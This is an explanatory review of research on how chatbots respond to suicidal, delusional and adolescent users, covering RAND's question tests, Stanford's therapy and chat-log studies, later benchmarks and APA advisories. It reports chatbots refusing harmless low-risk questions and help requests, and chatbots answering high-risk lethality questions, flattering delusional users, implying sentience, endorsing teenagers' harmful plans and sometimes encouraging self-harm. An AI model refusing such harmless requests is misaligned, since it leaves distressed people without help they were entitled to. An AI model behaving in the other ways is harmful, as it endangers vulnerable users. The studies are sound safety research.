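# How psychologists and psychiatrists assess chatbot risks to suicidal and adolescent users

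## How clinicians judge suicide risk, and how RAND tested chatbots against them

Many people now talk to AI chatbots about their mental health. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that one in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for some form of mental health support. They also cite OpenAI's figure that about 1.2 million people a week express a suicidal plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT. Psychologists, psychiatrists and health researchers have begun to test how chatbots respond to such people, usually by comparing the responses with what a trained clinician would do.

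Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with the intent to carry it out. Clinicians who hear of such thoughts ask about them openly. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*, published in MGH Psychiatry News, describes how clinicians assess risk in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. They note risk factors and protective factors (circumstances that raise or lower the danger), ask about thoughts, plans, behaviors and intent, and then label the risk minimal, low, moderate or high. The label guides what happens next. Someone at low risk may go home with a follow-up appointment and a written plan for crises, while someone in immediate danger needs company, a safe place and often emergency care.

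Risk factors alone have predicted who will attempt suicide only slightly better than chance, as Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) note in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* Part of the reason is that suicide is rare even among people with risk factors. About 13.2 million American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a year, and about 48,000 Americans die by suicide. Even if all of those deaths were among the 13.2 million, fewer than one in 250 of that group would die that year. More common risk factors, such as depression, do even less to identify who will die by suicide.

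People confide in several kinds of chatbots. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, will talk about nearly anything. Companies offer therapy chatbots as therapists or mental health support, and build companion chatbots, such as Replika, to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, tested general-purpose chatbots.

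### Thirty questions, a hundred times each

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND and ten colleagues published *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* in Psychiatric Services. It appeared on the day the Raine family sued OpenAI over their son's death. The team tested whether chatbots, which use large language models to produce their replies, answer harmless questions about suicide and hold back on dangerous ones.

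RAND researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide that a person might ask a chatbot (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). The questions covered policy and statistics, the process of an attempt, and therapeutic guidance. Thirteen clinicians, including psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels, from very low to very high. These levels apply to the questions, unlike the risk label in a hospital record, which applies to a person.

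The team then asked three chatbots, running GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, every question 100 times each, because a chatbot's reply to the same question varies. Two researchers coded each of the 9,000 replies as direct if it gave specific information in answer to the question, or indirect if it deflected, generalized or refused. For indirect replies, they also noted whether the chatbot suggested seeking help or gave a hotline number.

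The chatbots' responses mostly matched the clinicians' ratings at the two ends of the risk scale. None of the three directly answered any very-high-risk questions, the kind that ask for instructions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions, such as those about suicide statistics, but Gemini answered them only 25% of the time.

At the intermediate risk levels, the chatbots' responses varied little with the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT responded directly to high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about lethality, yet ChatGPT frequently declined low-risk requests for help, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts might find support online. When ChatGPT referred people to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

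The team compared the chatbots using odds ratios adjusted for the questions' risk level. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* gives these as 2.01 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini, relative to ChatGPT. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If ChatGPT answered some mix of questions directly 75% of the time, its odds would be 0.75/0.25, or 3. Claude's odds would be 3 × 2.01 = 6.03, which is a probability of 6.03/7.03, or about 86%. Gemini's would be 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, which is a probability of 0.27/1.27, or about 21%. In this example, Claude's odds of answering directly are twice ChatGPT's, but it answers directly only about 11 percentage points more often.

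We can't judge from either ratio which chatbot behaved better. A clinician would want a chatbot to give a direct answer to a person looking for help. Gemini's caution led it to avoid most of the high-risk questions, but also to withhold three quarters of the harmless replies it could have given.

The evidence for the middle levels is also weaker than it looks from the total of 9,000 replies. Only five of the 30 questions were high-risk, so if a chatbot always answered one of them instead of always refusing, its rate of direct responses at that level would rise by 20 percentage points. Asking a question a hundred times shows how the chatbot treats that question, but little about how it would treat others that a clinician would put at the same level. The team found no statistically significant difference between the odds of a direct response at the very low level and at the low, medium or high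 level. With so few questions at each level, this is weak evidence that the odds are the same, though the 78% is worrying regardless of the comparison.

McBain's team acknowledged other limits. The clinicians were a small convenience sample, and another panel might have graded the questions differently. A chatbot may have refused because of a keyword, not because it detected the danger. The questions were neatly worded and standardized, and each test consisted of one message and one reply, with no earlier conversation. If a patient asked about lethality, a clinician would ask why the patient wanted to know, but RAND's coding would presumably count that reply as indirect, the same as a curt refusal. The researchers also tested the models in 2024 through developer interfaces, which leave out any banners or filters the company adds to its consumer app.

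### Chatbots as judges of other people's replies

A few months earlier, in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, the same team (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade what helpers say to suicidal people. They used the revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), which consists of 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each with two possible replies. Test-takers rate all 48 replies from –3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between their ratings and those of a panel of experts on suicide, so lower is better. The best attainable score is 12.9.

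Claude scored 36.7, ChatGPT 45.7 and Gemini 54.5. In earlier studies, master's-level counselors had scored 54.7 before training in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it. Doctoral students in clinical psychology had scored 45.4, and a group of Italian psychiatrists 55.7. Claude did better than any group of people in the team's comparison, and Gemini did about as well as school staff without the training.

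On average, all three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did, ChatGPT by 0.86 points, Gemini by 0.73 and Claude by 0.61. ChatGPT gave the higher rating on 40 of the 48 replies. Its total error of 45.7 points averages about 0.95 per reply, only slightly more than its upward bias of 0.86, so nearly all of its error came from rating replies too highly.

These scores don't measure how well the models talk to suicidal people. "Serving as referee is not the same as active engagement," McBain and colleagues write. They recommend that companies check their models' replies against benchmarks built on expert ratings, of which SIRI-2 is a rare example. They also recommend that clinicians take part in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that uses people's evaluations of replies to adjust the model. McBain repeated that call when the study of 30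 questions came out. The team also had doubts about the standard safeguard of the time, the "hard stop," where a chatbot refers the user to a hotline and ends the conversation. They thought such a referral might help but could also be a missed opportunity.

### Whether the pattern holds in later models

In a June 2026 review of 11 studies, Elbarbary and colleagues concluded, as RAND had, that chatbots agree with experts at the extremes of risk but fail to distinguish the middle levels. This offers limited confirmation because RAND's study is one of the 11, the reviewers treat it as their most robust evidence, and the newest general-purpose models in the set date from 2024. The review also reports on patients. In cases of suicidal veterans, ChatGPT and Gemini rated the most acute cases lower than mental health professionals did and the least acute ones higher, and GPT-4o recommended hospital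 care for every veteran.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct check by putting RAND's 30 questions to three later OpenAI models. They found these shares of direct responses:

| Clinicians' risk level | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% |
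| High | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | under 1% |

GPT-5 came close to the pattern that the clinicians' grading implies, with direct answers becoming less frequent as risk rises. GPT-5.1 followed that pattern much less closely. It answered high-risk questions more readily than medium-risk ones, and it gave a direct response to one very-high-risk question 81% of the time, a lapse that none of the 2024 chatbots had shown. GPT-5.2 partly reversed this decline, but the results show that an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next.

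Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the therapy chatbot they compared with these models, so an independent replication would be welcome. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, which the authors count in its favor. But it also directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions and 27% of the low-risk ones. By RAND's standard, this is a more severe form of the fault Gemini had in 2024.

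Other tests from 2026 mostly measure whether a chatbot takes the steps a clinician would, rather than how directly it answers. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, evaluates whole conversations. One language model plays a user based on a written profile, the chatbot under test replies, and another model grades the conversation using up to 35 short questions that clinicians helped write. The questions cover whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and respects the limits of what an AI should do.

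When a model grades other models, its grades need checking, especially given the leniency McBain's team had found. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared the automated grades with those of six clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the grading model, GPT-4o, agreed with their consensus at 0.81. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians in 6.6% of the ratings compared and milder in another 6.6%, so it was not more lenient overall. The detailed rubric is probably part of the reason.

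The figures give some reason to doubt that the matter is settled. The models acting as judges caught only 77% to 85% of what the clinicians' consensus classed as having high potential for harm. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health. When they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm," the two ends of the scale.

In 53% of ratings, the clinicians marked down a chatbot (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3) because it never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. In a clinic, this is established before any decision about care. The chatbots rarely failed to notice signs of risk (1.5% of ratings).

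In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the company Scale AI, measured the same gap. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. The researchers tested 25 models on these conversations. Three language models graded the replies against the checklists, and the researchers had compared these models' verdicts with clinicians' own.

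The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. Muse Spark 1.2's replies are more than twice as long as the typical model's, though, and longer replies meet more criteria. Correcting for length drops it to seventh place, though the correction may be too strong. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the score tracks a clinician's overall judgment of a reply.

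The pattern across criteria is more reliable. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 82.5% of those for recognizing the crisis. It met fewer of the criteria for pointing to practical resources (70.3%) and for calming the situation (46.0%). In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one resource that the clinicians had asked for.

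The researchers examined 200 of the conversations in that 35.3% and found that 94.5% contained some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route, which comes to roughly 2% of all the conversations in which a model had fully recognized the crisis. Most of the 35.3% had crisis referrals that were too generic for the situation, or that appeared early and were missing from the final reply. Rein and colleagues cite less reassuring results from a run of VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models. Detection was the strongest dimension, and no model scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care.

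Some of the omissions look like a difference of opinion. When the researchers showed a model its own reply beside one that met the missing criterion, the model usually chose its own. When the reply lacked resources, 39% of the model's explanations included a justification for leaving them out. Clinicians could differ on this too, given what McBain's team wrote about hard stops. Length and tone also influenced the models' choices, so this test can't show why a model left something out.

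A 2026 result raises a concern similar to RAND's about refusals that follow surface cues. Claude Fable 5, which the researchers accessed through a developer interface, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34% of attempts at conversations in which the user was growing agitated, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at those about suicide planning. Some filter was evidently reacting to agitation more than to danger. The researchers could not tell whose filter it was, and people using the consumer app may never encounter it. Claude Fable 5.1 returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts.

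Chatbots have done worse in longer conversations and when signs of risk were indirect. In *DistressBench*, the models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn tests and 68.5% in conversations of mostly three turns, although the longer tasks may have been harder. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested chatbots on 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians and found that they generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the leading models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with a farewell note or a similar writing task when the user's distress should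 have been apparent.

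## Stanford's studies of therapy chatbots and of real conversations

RAND tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. A team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University studied the broader question of whether a chatbot could do a therapist's job. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) first worked out what good therapy involves and then tested whether language models provide it.

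The researchers collected ten documents that American and British health bodies publish or recommend for clinicians. Eight covered bipolar disorder, suicidal ideation, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with a clinical guideline and a therapy manual for each. The other two were the ethics code and multicultural guidelines of the American Psychological Association (APA). Two authors read all ten and drafted a list of themes with the team. Four authors then marked which themes appeared in which documents and discussed their disagreements. This process produced a list of 17 features of good care.

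Some of the features describe work that a chatbot can't do on its own, such as visiting clients at home or hospitalizing them when necessary. Others concern the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client. The team based its experiments on the last six features: a therapist should not stigmatize clients, collude with delusions, enable suicidal ideation, reinforce hallucinations or enable mania, and should redirect clients when their thinking needs challenging. Most of the manuals teach forms of cognitive behavioral therapy, so the list may underrepresent other traditions.

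The team also turned the 17 features into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. To give the models the best chance of performing well, the team used the prompt to tell them they were expert therapists and to list what good therapists do and avoid.

### Attitudes toward mental illness

Clinicians who stigmatize their clients often misdiagnose them or give them worse care. To test language models for stigma, the team borrowed a method from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They showed each model 72 short descriptions of imaginary people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, varying the person's gender, race and education. They asked the model, for example, whether it would be willing to work closely with the person or have them marry into the family, and how likely the person was to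 be violent.

GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1-405B, the largest Meta model tested, did so 75% of the time. Most models gave more stigmatizing answers about alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than about depression, and none gave stigmatizing answers about people with everyday troubles. Larger models were not necessarily better, since the 405B model did worse than a version about a sixth its size.

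It's hard to know what this means for clients. The survey included a question about having someone marry into the family, which doesn't apply to a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behavior in a conversation. Americans who answered the same questions in 2018 showed more stigma than GPT-4o toward depression and about as much toward alcohol dependence. No therapists took the survey, so the study can't show how far the models fall short of clinicians.

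### Ten test messages

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote two messages for each of five symptoms, with help from a psychiatrist on the team: suicidal ideation, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behavior. Replies to each message were judged appropriate or not by a yes-or-no question. For a client who believed they were dead, the question was whether the reply told them that they were probably alive. GPT-4o did the grading, after it and two team members had agreed almost perfectly in a check on 100 replies.

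The researchers gave the models each test message alone and also within transcripts of real therapy sessions with clients who had the same symptom. They cut a transcript off after 50 turns, 100 turns and so on, and replaced what the client had said next with the test message.

In one of the messages about suicidal ideation, the user mentions having just lost a job and then asks a factual question. Job loss is common and anyone could look up the answer for innocent reasons, but together they suggest that the person may be looking for a way to die. An appropriate reply would respond to the person's distress and withhold the facts. When GPT-4o received the message after part of a transcript, it expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then supplied the facts. Llama 3.1-405B also supplied them, but the smaller Llama models did not. RAND had found that chatbots'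 answers barely tracked clinicians' judgment at the middle levels of risk, even though its questions included no such context to interpret.

Overall, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time. They handled mania almost perfectly and suicidal ideation appropriately in about 80% of cases. On delusions, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B replied appropriately about 45% of the time. No model told the client who claimed to be dead that they were alive, though all invited the client to say more. A therapist might reasonably start that way too, so this criterion was strict.

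For comparison, the team hired 16 licensed American therapists through the freelancing site Upwork. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Each saw half of the messages and none of the transcripts, so the figure comes from about 80 replies. One of the authors graded them by hand.

The gap between therapists and models is wide, but the percentages for each symptom are based on only two messages. A model that always handled one message well and always failed the other would score 50%, which would be of little use in predicting how it would handle a third. The transcripts add less variety than their length suggests, since the researchers had only seven suitable ones for suicidal ideation and three for delusions. The researchers also concede that the test messages did not follow naturally from the transcripts, which may have confused the models. Even so, the models did slightly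 better with transcripts than without them. The system prompt helped far more, so people using a general-purpose chatbot without such instructions would probably have received worse replies than those in the study.

The researchers also sent the ten messages to five commercial chatbots: Pi, Serena, Noni from the therapy platform 7 Cups, and two "therapist" chatbots, one from OpenAI's GPT Store and one from Character.ai. They responded appropriately about half the time. Noni, the only one on a platform devoted to therapy, did worst, with about four appropriate replies out of ten. When the client claimed to be dead, Noni sympathized with their feelings "after passing away." Noni and the Character.ai chatbot also answered the factual question that followed the mention of a lost job. Each chatbot gave only ten replies, so one reply changes its score by ten percentage points and the ranking means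 little, but the failures are still serious. The Character.ai chatbot was titled "Licensed CBT Therapist" and had nearly 20 million chats.

Companion chatbots may be no safer. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a JAMA Network Open study in which companion chatbots responded to simulated teenagers worse than general-purpose chatbots did on all five measures, including empathy and referral to resources. The general-purpose chatbots failed to refer users to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations.

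### Whether therapy needs a person

Moore and colleagues attribute part of the problem to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. The APA describes therapy as combining support with confrontation, and sycophancy undermines the confrontation. Clients with delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts may have little insight into their own state, so a good therapist tests their beliefs against reality. Developers often train models on users' approval, which can make the models less likely to challenge those beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to please users, some of whom rewarded encouragement of self-harm. The models learned to recognize when a user wanted that encouragement and to give it.

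Better training might fix this, and the researchers count it among the practical barriers to using chatbots as therapists, but they think some other barriers are foundational. The guidelines stress the therapeutic alliance, and research links its quality to how well clients do. The researchers argue that an alliance requires someone with an identity and a stake in the relationship, and that empathy requires experiencing what another person is going through and caring about it, so a language model can offer neither. Some people find it easier to confide in a chatbot because no one is listening, but they also get no practice at being vulnerable with another person.

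The best evidence in favor of therapy chatbots is a randomized trial of Therabot, which was built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waitlist. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three problems fell more in the Therabot group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) puts the reductions among users at 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Dartmouth also reports that participants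 said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a human professional.

The trial weakens one part of the argument about alliance. In the paper, the alliance matters partly because clients' outcomes depend on it, but people in the trial reported something like an alliance with a chatbot, and their symptoms improved. No trial could refute the other part, the claim that chatbots lack empathy, if empathy by definition requires feeling something.

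The trial offers much less reassurance about people in crisis, because it tested a chatbot under close human supervision with the clients least likely to need emergency care. As Moore and colleagues point out, Heinz's team screened out anyone with active suicidal ideation, mania or psychosis. A second model checked for signs of crisis, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent so they could correct unsafe or false advice. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial with Nicholas Jacobson, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. A waitlist is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it receive nothing. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a later review, calls for larger trials, ideally against an active alternative.

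### Real conversations that went wrong

Test messages show how a chatbot behaves at a moment researchers choose. To study what happens over months of use, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey the team advertised, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who report emotional harm from AI. The team kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

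The researchers defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots said, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. They compared its labels with their own on 560 messages. Gemini agreed with the majority of them 78% of the time, but they rejected about four in ten of the labels it had applied. They recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people read them.

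Two researchers read all 81 user messages that Gemini had flagged for thoughts of suicide or self-harm and confirmed 69, though Gemini may have missed others. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These categories can overlap.

The 9.9% amounts to about seven cases. Gemini labeled the chatbots' replies, and the researchers did not check all of those labels by hand, so a few errors could change the figure considerably. The 56.4% is less sensitive to such errors but still poor. Acknowledging feelings is good clinical practice, but a clinician who heard such thoughts would do more than that. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot, though the logs alone are not enough to establish what part the chatbot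 played.

Sycophancy was far more common than explicit encouragement of self-harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages met at least one of the codes for sycophancy, though that total is somewhat inflated because it includes summaries of what the user had just said, which therapists also give. More tellingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. A chatbot would typically rephrase a thought, extend it, and tell the user that it was unique and had enormous implications. One user came to believe they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

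The chatbots also took part in what looked to users like a relationship. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The researchers suspect that such messages keep people talking. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express romantic interest, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

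The sample can show what happens in some harmful conversations, but not how often conversations become harmful. Everyone had reported harm or had family who did, and the study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. The team had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes. Two users supplied nearly half of the messages, so the totals largely reflect their conversations. Only four participants gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55, so the study provides little evidence about adolescents.

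Many participants went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, and Moore and colleagues infer that giving people a crisis line's phone number may not be enough for everyone. RAND's researchers shared this doubt. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring a system in which crisis workers review flagged conversations and join the chat themselves. They also want general-purpose chatbots to stop expressing affection for users or claiming to be sentient.

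### What other teams have found

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, researchers in Poland, reached a similar verdict on commercial products after testing 29 chatbots for a 2025 paper in Scientific Reports. Scienceline reports that 24 of these were made for mental health and five were general-purpose. The researchers based their messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool, and escalated them from low mood to an imminent suicide attempt. None of the chatbots met the full standard for an adequate response; 15 were marginal and 14 inadequate.

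Much of the shortfall concerned emergency numbers. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most chatbots gave American numbers, and only just over half gave the right one even after learning where the user was. The same replies would have served an American better, so the "none out of 29" result partly reflects the user's location, though a number that doesn't work is a serious fault for someone in Poland or India.

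The Polish team thinks a chatbot in this situation should say outright that it cannot help and tell the user to call a professional immediately. But chatbots may also be too cautious, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. It cites a study in which only 4% of chatbots' replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues used an automated audit to study how risk develops during a conversation (*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Nature Medicine, August 2026). A language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission to do something risky. It played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.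 Another model scored every turn.

The title refers to how ordinary kindness can do harm. When a user with OCD asks whether something is contaminated, reassurance from the chatbot brings brief relief but teaches the user to ask again, which maintains the compulsion. A user with psychosis may likewise grow more certain of their suspicions if the chatbot says they make sense. A reply that would comfort most people can thus be bad treatment for a particular person, and a test that scores one reply at a time may miss this.

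Concerning behavior tended to increase as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some of the increase may come from the study's design, since the simulated users were meant to probe for weaknesses and could keep pushing. But the chatbots' own replies also appear to contribute. According to the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the exchanges that followed safer. The university warns that the audit was a stress test and does not estimate how often such problems arise in ordinary use.

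None of the conversations lasted more than ten turns, while the longest in the Stanford logs ran to 5,067 messages. None of these studies tested chatbots under controlled conditions at close to that length, so it is unknown how far the trend continues.

Newer models did better in the audit, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behavior and Grok 4 the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, which might have affected its result. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but Transluce's simulations from August 2026 also suggest that newer models have improved. Axios reports that leading models had become much less likely to reinforce delusions, the symptom on which GPT-4o did worst in the Stanford test. But most models were willing to help distressed users write farewell notes, which resembles the mistake in the example of the lost job.

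## The American Psychological Association on adolescents, and its appeals to regulators

Researchers could learn little about adolescents from Stanford's chat logs. Adolescents are the users who most concern the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest organization of psychologists in the United States. Since late 2024, the APA has asked two federal agencies to investigate chatbots, testified to both houses of Congress and published two health advisories on AI. Few researchers had followed young people who use chatbots, so the APA has argued mainly from what psychologists know about adolescent development.

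### The advisory of June 2025

The first advisory, the American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), came out on June 3. Mitch Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, led the expert panel that wrote it, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). Dorothy Espelage, who studies bullying, and at least one other panelist had worked on the APA's earlier advice about social media.

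The panel defined adolescence as roughly ages 10 to 25 and warned that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity." It called AI's effects on this group "nuanced and complex." The panelists did not want adolescents to avoid AI, which they thought could help students brainstorm and summarize as long as students question what it produces.

Most of the recommendations, which Kaminske summarizes in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, are for developers. The panel wanted them to remind adolescents regularly that they are talking to a bot, encourage contact with people, cut back on persuasive design, set protective defaults and test their products rigorously. It said chatbots that give health information should give it accurately or warn explicitly and repeatedly that it may be wrong, and should point users to someone like a school counselor or pediatrician. The panel advised parents to talk with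 their children about misinformation and about what some bots are designed to do. It asked schools to teach AI literacy in core subjects, and lawmakers to set guidelines for that teaching and to regulate AI systems designed for adolescents.

### How a chatbot might affect development

Prinstein (2025) gave the fullest account of the reasoning in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The argument starts with how the brain develops. Around puberty, the regions associated with emotion and the craving for social rewards, such as attention and praise from peers, mature quickly. The prefrontal cortex, which is responsible for controlling impulses and weighing risks, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. Prinstein describes adolescents in the years between as "all gas pedal and weak brakes," meaning that they badly want approval and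 have limited ability to restrain that want.

A chatbot can offer approval at any hour and sound as if it cares. The June panel thought adolescents might struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the panel's conclusion that young people are therefore likely to have "heightened trust" in AI characters, especially those that present themselves as friends or mentors.

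People learn empathy and compromise partly by working through small conflicts and misunderstandings with one another. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything, as the ones in Stanford's logs tended to, offers no such practice, and Prinstein adds that time spent with a chatbot takes time away from practicing with other people. He thinks this can become a cycle in which adolescents who find friendships difficult retreat to a chatbot because it feels safe, fall further behind in social skills, get rejected by other people, and return to the chatbot.

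The research on brain development is the strongest part of this argument, but it concerns how adolescents respond to people. One study Prinstein cites, for example, is about the influence of "likes" from peers on social media. Praise from a chatbot may not influence a teenager as strongly if they know that no one is behind it. The point about lost hours also depends on what the chatbot replaces, since a teenager who would otherwise have watched television loses no practice with friends.

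The evidence on loneliness is weaker. Prinstein acknowledges that some studies found companion chatbots reduced adults' loneliness in the short term, but he reports that others found they worsened it over time. He also reports that adolescents who use AI for companionship are consistently lonelier and in worse mental health. Those findings come from cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at a single point in time, so they can't show whether chatbots make adolescents lonely or lonely adolescents turn to chatbots. The only work he cites here is an unpublished manuscript whose title describes a study of young adults. The APA's definition of adolescents includes 24-year-olds, but the senators probably had younger people in mind.

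Prinstein disclosed in a footnote that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data under review, and explained that technology was moving faster than research. But one of his claims goes well beyond the two works he cites for it. He wrote that, according to emerging research, children and adolescents are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers. Judging by their titles, the works are a study of social media use and mental health, and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators.

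Two months later, a different panel reported a contrasting figure in the American Psychological Association's own *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). It said that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. Although that share is large, the panel presented it as an exception to a general preference for talking to people.

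### How many teenagers seek support, and what they might be told

Prinstein told the senators that he had seen no epidemiological data on how many people use chatbots for therapy. College students had told him that almost everyone they knew used AI for psychological support.

National surveys have since produced much lower figures. McBain, who led RAND's tests of chatbots, also led a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, published in JAMA Network Open in November 2025. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22% among those 18 and over. In a Pew Research Center survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, published in February 2026, 12% said they had gotten emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

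Of the young people in McBain's survey who had sought such advice, about two thirds did so at least monthly and 93% found it helpful. They may have found it helpful because the advice was good, but people also tend to like being agreed with, which is the APA's worry about sycophancy.

Surveys of companion chatbots give higher numbers because they cover a broader activity. In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist who served on the June panel cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about technology. The survey found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Among those who had used them, 19% spent at least as much time with them as with their real friends. Prinstein's argument about lost practice most plausibly applies to this group, which is about 14% of all teenagers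 (0.19 × 0.72).

Researchers have mostly tested what chatbots tell distressed teenagers by posing as teenagers. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, tested ten chatbots, including therapy, companion and general-purpose ones. He presented each chatbot with three fictional teenagers, each of whom asked it to support two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Four chatbots endorsed at least half of the six ideas they were given, and none opposed all six.

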